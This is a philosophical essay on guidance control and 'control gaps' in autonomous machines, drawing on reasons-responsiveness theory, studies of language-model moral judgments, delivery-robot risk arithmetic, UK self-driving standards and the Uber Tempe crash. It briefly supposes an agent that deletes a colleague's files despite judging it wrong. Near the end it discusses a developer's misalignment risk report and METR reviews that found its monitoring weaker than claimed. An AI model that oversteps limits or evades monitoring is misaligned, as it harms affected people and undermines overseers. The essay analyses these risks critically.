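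Some people will doubt that Tony's blindness excuses him. Coates and Swenson discuss bigots, who may be unaware of their reasons to treat everyone equally, yet many of us think they especially deserve resentment. We can leave open whether Tony is to blame when we ask about control, because either way he is not guiding his conduct by a reason that should govern it.

### Does acting on one reason show that an agent could act on any?

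Fischer and Ravizza require only that a mechanism react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one scenario, because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

Mele challenged this with the example of Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left the house if it had been on fire, because he fears fire more than going outside. Leaving in that one scenario is enough to make him weakly reactive, and Fischer and Ravizza accept that he satisfies their conditions. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home when it would take something as frightening as a fire to make him leave.

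In their *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza say that Fred is responsible but probably not blameworthy. Being responsible, in their sense, makes him a candidate for reactions such as resentment, but it does not mean that anyone should resent him. They want to distinguish Fred, whose fear is strong but resistible, from a person with an irresistible urge or one whose brain somebody else is controlling. They think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any, so they hold that Fred's mechanism could have reacted even to the wedding.

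Fischer was more flexible in 2006. He said he could accept a stronger condition, with "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to extreme reasons might not be enough for responsibility. He added that someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. By 2010 he was saying he could drop the "all of a piece" claim, if necessary, without giving up his main conclusions.

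This seems wise, because much of the argument depends on the claim. When we blame people for ignoring a particular reason, the theory's evidence that they were in control is, as McKenna and Paul Russell have pointed out, that they would have acted on a different one. If reactivity can have gaps, that evidence may be irrelevant. McKenna suggests requiring reactivity in more than one scenario, though still less than the regular pattern that receptivity needs. He credits Mele with observing that it is hard to say how much less.

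Coates and Swenson keep a low threshold and measure how far an agent exceeds it. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who leaves his friend at the airport because he would rather watch a favourite film. Both would have got up for a million dollars or a fire. But Thomas would also have got up if he had been slightly less lazy or the television had been slightly worse, whereas Marcia would have got up only if a great deal had been different. On this measure, an agent is more reactive the less would have to change for it to act on a sufficient reason. Shepherd's measure of control instead counts how often an agent succeeds.

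### What counts as the same mechanism?

We cannot hold a mechanism fixed unless we can tell when it has changed. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug called Plezu and resists it only when a very strong reason gives him more energy or focus. They conclude that the strong reason activates a different mechanism, so Brown's resistance does not show that his usual mechanism can react. McKenna sees no basis for this conclusion, since we could just as well say that Brown has a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. A mechanism's ability to react to one reason would then not show that it can react to any other.

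Fred's case also seems no different from Brown's, since a fire would presumably give him energy and focus too. If the fire brought a new mechanism into play, his escape from the house would give us no evidence about the mechanism that kept him at home on the wedding day.

Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of what makes mechanisms the same. They rely on what seems natural in each case and ask readers to check that they have been consistent. Ginet proposed avoiding the problem by asking whether the agent "as he actually was" would have responded to other reasons. Fischer was open to this but suspected that we would then need to decide which features belong to the agent as he actually was. Haji's more specific approach holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, what gives that desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of values. On this approach, a severe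 addict acts from a different mechanism than an ordinary person does, and the addict's mechanism reacts to too few reasons.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carolina Sartorio thinks the theory can do without mechanisms. In her view, the causes of Frank's banjo playing include the absence of reasons to stop, such as a request from Hendrix, so his sensitivity to reasons is already part of what actually happened.

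Until this dispute is settled, anyone who tests an agent's control should state what they held fixed. A tired driver at the end of a shift may pass the test if we treat his tiredness as a temporary circumstance, but fail if we treat it as part of how he was driving.

### From responsibility to shortfalls

Fischer and Ravizza set their threshold to separate agents who can be responsible from agents who cannot. It is too low for identifying control gaps, which requires knowing whether an agent has enough control for the situation it is in. Fred and Marcia both pass. A bus driver who noticed every hazard but would brake only for something as alarming as a fire might also pass, even though he should not be allowed to drive.

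The components of the theory are more useful than the threshold because they show where control has failed. Tony does not recognise a reason, so strengthening his will would not help. Fred presumably knows he ought to be at the wedding, so telling him more about it would be pointless. Mary recognises reasons and acts on them, but from preferences that a surgeon gave her. We might never discover this from her behaviour, since a woman who had reached the same views by herself could behave identically.

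A shortfall can also be general or local. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is 14, with Davis, who is 37. Each robbed a shop, and each would have refrained if they had learned that it had security cameras. Coates and Swenson suggest that Alexandra is less responsible because, at her age, she is less able to appreciate moral reasons in general. Tony's defect is local because it concerns only one person, and he would seem perfectly considerate to anyone who saw him with his other acquaintances. The delivery robot's failure to recognise wheelchair users was also local.

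## Can a machine have guidance control, or only imitate it?

Some philosophers think a machine could behave exactly as a considerate person would and still have no guidance control, because it can only react to inputs that happen to coincide with reasons. Others see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have it. The definition of a control gap allows for either answer, since it covers the control an agent should have *or* emulate. But we still need to know what emulation involves, and whether it matters if a machine can only emulate guidance control.

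### Right conduct for no reason

In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected to autonomous weapons on the ground that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They imagined a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers, yet something still seems wrong with his killing them. An autonomous weapon hates nobody, but they thought it was like a sociopath because it has no moral reasons for what it does. Their objection applies even to a weapon that never picks the wrong target, though they accepted that a large enough improvement on human soldiers could outweigh it.

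They also argued that no set of rules can capture morality, so nobody could program a machine to make moral judgements. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine doesn't have to deliberate by following rules.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines cannot act for moral reasons, because doing so requires valuing something, and valuing something requires the ability to feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot and moves when you tell it that this hurts. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. On this view, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because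 it cannot care that the person's arms ache.

She expects this to affect behaviour too, because programmers have to give a machine proxies in place of moral reasons. A rule against making people cry would prevent much suffering, but it would also stop the machine from vaccinating children. The programmers could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine might still go wrong in the next situation they hadn't foreseen.

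### Moral agency without feeling

The case for machines often begins with organisations. Many philosophers accept that a company can be responsible for what it does, although the company itself feels no guilt. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that any entity can bear responsibility if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
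- It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
- It has the control required to choose between its options.

List sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent a system from meeting these conditions. Well-organised companies can meet them because they have procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that we can challenge it with reasons and ask it to justify itself.

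A critic could reply that a company is conversable only because its members are. List answers that a different mechanism could make a machine conversable. This may be true, but the example of companies cannot prove it, since every company contains conscious people.

Semler argues, without relying on organisations, that a moral agent needs four capacities: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Semler holds that none of these requires consciousness. Pain is the hardest case for this claim. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the agent to work out its obligations.

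Véliz accepts that we can understand pains we have never had, but thinks we must have felt some pain and pleasure first. Semler doubts that this experience explains our understanding. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine how the octopus feels. These examples all involve people who can feel something, as Semler admits, so they do not show that a being without any feelings could understand morality. But they are a reason for Véliz to explain what a small amount of feeling contributes. Neither List nor Semler claims that any existing machine is a moral agent.

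### Owning the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own. Semler's four capacities do not include ownership, so a machine could have all four and still lack guidance control in the original sense.

Ownership depends partly on seeing oneself as a fair target for reactions such as resentment. A machine might represent its own effects and predict that people will resent them, but it could correctly regard itself as a *fair* target only if it is a moral agent, which is the point in dispute. If Fischer dropped this condition, as he said he was willing to do, a machine could achieve ownership much more easily.

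Another obstacle is that a machine's designers gave it its dispositions, much as the surgeon gave Mary hers. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is strongest for a machine that can reconsider the dispositions it was given. Véliz denies that machines can do this, and says that a killer robot could not become a pacifist by reflecting on the harm it does.

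Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the problem by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you cannot blame the coin for the result. In their approach, the machine does not have to own its mechanism, because their tracing condition requires at least one of the people who design or use it to have the necessary understanding.

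### Emulation as tracking

A machine emulates guidance control when its behaviour changes with the relevant reasons and stays the same when only irrelevant things change. It does not have to look or sound human. A lift door does this in a limited way when it reopens because a passenger's arm has interrupted a beam of light. But it may close on a dog lead too thin to interrupt the beam, because it responds to the beam rather than to the danger.

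Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, based on Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge, makes this idea more precise. They illustrate Nozick's account with a Wimbledon final. You see Federer about to beat Nadal, leave the room, and return to find him serving for the match. You switch off the television, believing he is the new champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and based on good evidence, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

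Nozick held that knowledge requires a belief to follow the truth, meaning that you would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Both requirements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so one correct answer cannot show that they hold.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to a military system that checks whether children are present at a target:

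- If there were no children at the target, the system would not indicate that there were.
- If there were children at the target, the system would indicate that there were.

Both conditionals are necessary. A system that reported children at every target would never miss a child, but the commander would learn nothing from its reports. One that never reported children would raise no false alarms but would miss every child.

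Besides detecting the children, the system must track the moral reasons of the people using it. If it detected children and the attack continued unchanged, it would be tracking their presence but not the reason to stop. If the people at the target were instead young men carrying explosives, the commander might be allowed to attack them. The commander's reasons would then be different, and the system's behaviour should change accordingly.

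The people using a system can also affect whether it tracks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the aircraft has. A crew that knows about the error can rely on the gauge, but a new crew cannot.

Tracking requires less than guidance control in one respect, since the system needs no general capacity for moral understanding. But it can also require more. Fischer and Ravizza's test for reactivity requires an agent to act on only one sufficient reason to do otherwise, whereas a tracking system has to respond to the reasons that matter where it operates. If those include everyone's pain, a machine that, like Tony, didn't respond to one person's pain would fail to track them.

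### Why tracking needs a threshold

Many machine-learning systems work with probabilities and sometimes make mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think this prevents such systems from tracking, because the conditionals concern how a system responds to the world, however it works inside. Human lookouts make mistakes too, and if a single error in any possible circumstances disqualified a system, hardly anything would track. We may therefore need a reasonable threshold for how reliable the response must be for a particular purpose.

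Suppose a detector misses children at 2 of 100 test sites where there are children, and raises false alarms at 10 of 100 where there are none. Missing a child could be fatal, whereas a false alarm might only delay an attack, so the two kinds of error need different limits. Overall accuracy could be misleading, because if only 10 sites in 1,000 had children, a detector that never reported any would be right at 99 per cent of sites.

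Tracking with a threshold resembles Shepherd's success rate, but the tester must also change the relevant fact and check whether the system's response changes with it. This test would expose the classifier that identified wolves by the snow.

### Do language models track moral reasons?

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This claim is now harder to maintain because a reason in the prompt can change a language model's answer. Such a change does not show that the model understands the reason, but it lets researchers test whether the answers change for the right reasons.

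Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared a range of models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States, using 22 dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did when a moral rule conflicted with a better outcome. A second study, with 490 participants, replicated this and found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question changed which action "no" supported. A model with this bias might advise a doctor against stopping a treatment and also against continuing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people did not show them.

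Other researchers have changed the content of the dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They made the benefits of breaking the rule more explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family members. They asked for each judgement 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

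A larger shift in a model's answers is not necessarily a better response to reasons. The hostages are in the same danger whether or not the prompt mentions their screams, and philosophers disagree about how far we may favour our families. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's judgements shifted by 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suffering and relationships. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers the way people did. A model can therefore give acceptable answers to a fixed set of test questions and still respond badly when the facts change.

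Sauter and Schirmer could also make a model more or less sensitive to these changes by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. This is useful for emulation, but it complicates ownership, since an outsider can decide how much a consideration affects the model's judgement.

A model that tracks moral reasons should also give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Random variation could explain this, since the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 per cent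 of verdicts.

Some of those changes may be defensible, because readers can draw different conclusions from a confession and a neutral report. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. In a smaller sample, verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time between structured prompts that differed in details such as whether the model had to explain its verdict before or after giving it.

The language a story is written in can also affect a model's verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that when only the language changed between English and Chinese, nine models changed their verdicts on dilemmas from the same forum at rates ranging from 12.2 per cent for DeepSeek to 28 per cent for Ernie. Some of this may again be random variation, but Ernie's rate is high enough to concern anyone using it in both languages.

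Greater consistency may not solve the problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained to produce moral arguments using rewards it generated itself. Before training, it reversed 14.3 per cent of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas when the options appeared in the opposite order. Training reduced this to 6.6 per cent. But a measure of how often it sided with whichever party to the conflict was narrating barely changed, falling from 45.3 to 44 per cent. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples worked better, reducing the two figures to 2.1 and 26.8 per cent. Randomly chosen examples also made its verdicts more consistent, but did not make it less likely to side with the narrator.

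Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most providers followed the rules more firmly in the original dilemmas. Added context had less effect on newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, but more on newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. A smaller effect could mean that a model is better at ignoring emotive wording, or that it is missing something important. The models named in these studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates may be out of date, and the results are more useful as a guide to what to test.

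### From verdict to action

In these experiments, models judge written dilemmas but do not have to act on their judgments. The results therefore provide evidence about receptivity but not about reactivity. A model might label deleting a colleague's files as wrong and then delete them while tidying a shared drive.

We also cannot assume that the reason a model gives is the one that produced its verdict, since, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note, the model may have reached the verdict first and rationalised it afterwards. To test reactivity, we would have to give an agent a task and the means to complete it, introduce a reason to stop, and check whether it recognises the reason and whether it stops. We would also have to run the task without that reason, because an agent that always stops is not responding to the reason. An agent that recognised the reason but carried on would have the same kind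 of shortfall as Fred.

### What difference does it make?

A machine's risk depends more on what it does than on whether it understands why. If two cars would behave identically in every situation they might meet, a pedestrian is equally safe with either, even if only one understands danger. We can never test every situation, so understanding could still be valuable if it helped a machine cope with situations its designers did not foresee. But understanding does not guarantee safety, as drunk drivers show. Feelings can even make an agent more dangerous. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's suggestion that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they do not feel fear or frustration.

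This is also a reason not to make moral agency a general condition for using machines. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives can bear responsibility for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check the AI's quality. If the concern is safety, we can test how well a machine emulates guidance control without first settling whether it is a moral agent.

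The objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would remain, since better emulation would not give a weapon moral reasons for killing. They object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, however well it chooses, and their objection seems much weaker when the machine is deciding when to brake.

Whether a machine has guidance control or only imitates it is crucial to whether it can deserve blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that an agent without enough moral control is exempt from blame, so even a perfect imitation would not make a machine blameworthy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to respond to human expressions of blame. Responding to blame might help them correct their mistakes, but a robot can learn from criticism without deserving it. Véliz thinks locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, because it does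 not value its freedom. Her greater worry is that blaming machines would let their designers and users escape responsibility and encourage them to be reckless.

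## How much control should an autonomous system have?

An autonomous system needs enough control to keep the risks it imposes on other people within morally acceptable limits. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, an agent has a control gap if and only if it exposes others to risks that are morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. An agent whose risks are acceptable therefore has no control gap, however little it responds to reasons.

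This makes the definition easier to apply, because an engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone and compare that figure with a limit.

### The drunk driver and the sober driver

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks arrive at the test by comparing two drivers who have accidents. The first is drunk. By driving drunk, he exposes other people to a risk so high that it is morally unacceptable, as our reactions to such crashes make clear. The second is sober and neither negligent nor reckless. Perhaps the sun was in her eyes. She is not to blame for her accident, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that it falls within the range of acceptable risk, however much harm it does.

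The two drivers differ in the risk they imposed by driving as they did. The harm they caused cannot be what separates them, because the sober driver's crash might be the worse one. The sober driver also imposed a risk, but any society that allows driving accepts some risk of this kind.

It is less clear that a risk is acceptable whenever nobody is to blame for the accident. Suppose the brakes fail in one new car in ten because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Nobody is to blame for the first crash, yet it would be odd to call the risk acceptable. The argument may also be circular. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use control gaps to explain why designers and manufacturers are to blame for some accidents, so we cannot always use blame to identify the gaps. We need a way to decide how much risk is too much that doesn't depend on blame.

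### Are people the right yardstick?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are wary of the simple answer that a machine needs as much control as a person doing the same job, because of what they call the "anthropomorphic mistake". They first identify this mistake in arguments about blame. Sparrow, for example, pointed out that a person who did what the autonomous weapon in his example does would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if the weapon is a minimal agent, a young child is a better comparison than an adult, and we do not blame young children.

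Using people as the benchmark for acceptable risk could set the standard too low. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we may forgive flaws that are part of the human condition but be less lenient towards similar flaws in machines that need not have them. The sober driver blinded by low sun cannot replace her eyes, but if the sun blinds a self-driving car's only camera, the manufacturer could have fitted a second kind of sensor. The same accident might therefore reveal a control gap in the car but not in the driver.

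The philosophers Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) have criticised the risk standard as too permissive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the criticism to be that a machine would become admissible as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people, and reply that their account does not imply this, since the standard may well be higher for machines than for people.

That answer does not address the whole objection. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also imagine an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If he does something wrong, his good record does not make it an accident. A stricter limit would not help, because any limit above zero still allows some harms.

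The comparison is imperfect because the employee, unlike a minimal agent, is a moral agent who can answer for what he did on that occasion. But the people behind a machine can answer for what they did, and a low total risk does not always excuse them. If the delivery company's engineers know that their robots block one particular ramp and could fix this in an afternoon, they should do so even if the fleet as a whole is very safe. The risk standard can allow for this if it also requires that nobody could easily have reduced the risk. We then cannot use a single number to decide whether a machine has enough control.

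### The delivery robots in numbers

Some invented figures for the delivery robots show how the test works. Suppose a fleet meets wheelchair users at kerb ramps 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. A robot blocks the ramp in 2 per cent of these encounters, which makes 146 blockings a year. One blocking in 1,000 leads to an injury, because the wheelchair user is stuck in the road. The expected number of injuries is then:

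7,300 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.146 a year

This is about one injury every seven years. If the acceptable limit is 0.05 a year, or one injury every twenty years, the fleet imposes nearly three times the acceptable risk and has a control gap. The gap would probably be latent for some time, since the chance of no injury in any one year is about 86 per cent.

The engineers could close the gap by making the robots more responsive. If one in 1,000 blockings causes an injury, the limit allows 50 blockings a year, so the robots could block the ramp in at most about 0.7 per cent of encounters.

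The city could also close it by making cars drive more slowly near the crossings. Suppose this cuts the chance that a blocking leads to an injury from 0.001 to 0.0003:

7,300 × 0.02 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.044 a year

The fleet is now within the limit, but the robots are no more responsive than before. They still treat a woman in a wheelchair as a bollard and block the ramp 146 times a year.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept results like this. They hold that we can close a control gap either by giving an agent more control or by reducing the amount it needs. Slower traffic reduces the amount needed, but drivers then lose time because the company has not improved its software.

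### Who sets the limit?

If the limit had been 0.15 injuries a year, the fleet would have had no control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe the right level as the one "deemed to be morally acceptable" for that type of agent, which leaves open who decides. If regulators decide, a lax one could eliminate control gaps by raising the limit. It makes more sense to say that regulators try to find the morally acceptable level and can get it wrong, because otherwise the standard could not be used to criticise them.

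Someone also has to decide what type of agent a machine is. One injury every seven years may look good if the delivery robot counts as a small van, but if it counts as a pavement user, the natural comparison is with pedestrians, who rarely trap anyone in the road.

Great Britain has tried to set a limit for self-driving vehicles in words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the roads should be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, includes draft principles and describes the disagreements behind them.

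The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When a later government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

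The 2026 draft requires vehicles to drive at least as well as a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The benchmark therefore resembles Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's sober driver. Some respondents thought it too low for machines with such capabilities, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and that demanding one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. The strength of this reply depends on whether deploying the vehicles earlier would prevent more injuries than holding them to a stricter standard.

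The draft's ten principles mostly concern how a vehicle behaves. For example, the vehicle should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and act in ways other road users can understand. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. There would be too few automated vehicles on British roads to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, collision rates vary by type of road, and the figures would be available only after the government had authorised the vehicles.

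Even if the invented delivery fleet never injured anyone, it would have to operate on the same scale for about 60 years to show with 95 per cent confidence that its injury rate was below 0.05 a year. Regulators cannot wait that long, so they have to rely partly on tests of behaviour. But a standard in words leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it than a numerical one does. In research for the department, members of the public moderately supported the standard "careful and competent" but often found it ambiguous.

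The standard is not yet fully in operation. The principles published in June were a draft. The wider scheme also needs secondary legislation, and the UK government's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for it. A proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase and should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

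### What an average can hide

A low average risk, like a high overall success rate, can hide a danger to a few people. Suppose that, before the city slows the traffic, the delivery robots also pass 730,000 other pedestrians a year without blocking any of them. Overall, the robots then block about one in every 5,000 people they meet and injure one in every five million. For wheelchair users alone, the figures are one in 50 and one in 50,000. A company that published only the overall figures would conceal the risk to wheelchair users, even though those figures were accurate.

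The risk standard concerns the risks to which an agent exposes others, and a risk may be unacceptable partly because one group bears all of it while other people get the benefit. We can therefore set a limit for each group as well as for the total, rather than relying on the overall average. Similarly, the sixth principle in the British draft is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should show consideration towards people who are more at risk, including disabled people. If a city applied the sixth principle to the delivery robots, they might fail it even after the traffic had slowed down, because wheelchair users would still bear all of the added risk at the ramps.

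Separate figures help only if someone has chosen the right groups. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which reports 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists. But "pedestrians" includes an adult at a crossing and a child getting off a school bus, and robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses. We could keep dividing the groups by age, disability or time of day until each contained only a few people, but no injury statistics could reveal a blind spot that concerns one person, as in Tony's case.

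The choice of harms matters as much as the choice of groups. The limit of 0.05 covers only injuries, but most people the robots block are not injured. They are stranded in the road, perhaps frightened, and unable to use a ramp the city built for them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that control gaps can lead to ethical violations as well as harm. If keeping someone off the pavement wrongs her, the slower traffic has reduced the risk of injury but not the number of wrongs, and the fleet may still have a control gap. The standard yields a sensible result here only if we count such wrongs among the risks.

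### Does control still do any work?

If unacceptable risk is enough for a control gap, it may seem that we could stop talking about control. The original account by Hindriks and Veluwenkamp suggests this, because it starts from the requirement that machines pose an acceptable level of risk and treats a shortfall in control as the result of failing to meet it.

But some machines are dangerous even though their control is fine. Suppose a delivery robot gives way to everyone who needs the ramp but has a battery that might explode. It imposes an unacceptable risk, so on a literal reading of the test it has a control gap. Yet responding better to people would not make the battery safer, and the fault looks like an ordinary product defect. The test should therefore cover only risks that come from how an agent behaves. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks probably intend this, since they add that an agent with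 a control gap lacks what it needs to respond to moral reasons, or to act as if it did.

Control also helps explain why a risk is low and what could raise it. Suppose two cities have fleets of the same size, each with 7,300 wheelchair encounters a year. In the first, traffic is fast, but the robots block the ramp in only 0.6 per cent of encounters. In the second, they block it in 2 per cent, but traffic is slow. Both fleets can expect 0.044 injuries a year. If the second city lets cars speed up again, expected injuries there return to 0.146 a year, even though the robots have not changed. In the first city, the greater concern is a software update that makes the robots worse at recognising wheelchairs. A regulator who knew only the injury rates would not know what to monitor in either city.

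The same issue arises on a larger scale with advanced AI models. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses the danger from misalignment, which means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument combines claims about what the models can do, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, with claims about how they are disposed to behave, such as that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also includes claims about safeguards that could prevent a catastrophe if a model did turn out to be misaligned.

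Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

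The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. After seeing examples the company left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Under the risk standard, their verdict means that the models probably had no control gap that could lead to catastrophe. They may still have had gaps that could lead to lesser harms. The verdict also does not show that the models responded well to moral reasons, since an agent that can do little damage needs little guidance control. Safer surroundings made the delivery fleet acceptable, but these models were acceptable largely because they could cause only limited harm.

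A control gap can open when a system becomes more capable. If a model gains the ability to cause a catastrophe but its responsiveness to reasons stays the same, it needs more guidance control than before but has no more of it. The doubts about Anthropic's methods make this harder to manage, because a developer might not notice when the risk has become unacceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base their standard on the risk an agent poses, but do not say how cautious we should be when we cannot estimate that risk well.

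AI capabilities may already have been approaching a level that called for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered the risks of using AI to do AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A developer that relies on its models' limited capabilities to keep risk low has to repeat the assessment for each stronger model, since that model may need more control than the last.

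## How have shortfalls arisen in vehicles and aircraft?

After a serious accident, investigators can often establish what a machine's sensors registered, how its software interpreted the readings and what the machine did next. Injury rates lack this detail. Four cases have left such records: a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a robotaxi that dragged another along a street in San Francisco, robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, and two airliners of the same model that crashed less than five months apart. In all four, the steering, brakes or control surfaces did what the software commanded, so the machines had causal control.

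### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. It struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. In the driver's seat was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

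The software controlled the steering, throttle and brakes, and should have responded to a person walking into the car's lane. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her from then on, but its classification of her kept changing.

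| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
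| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The changes mattered because the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified the object. It normally combined those positions with the usual goal of an object of that type to predict movement, so after each change it could use only the woman's new label. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it, and that unknown objects would stay where they were, so none of these labels led it to predict that she would keep walking across the road. Labelling her a pedestrian might not have helped immediately either, because the software gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crossing. It could still predict their path from their speed if it went on classifying them as pedestrians.

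Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard, but its software did not take it into account.

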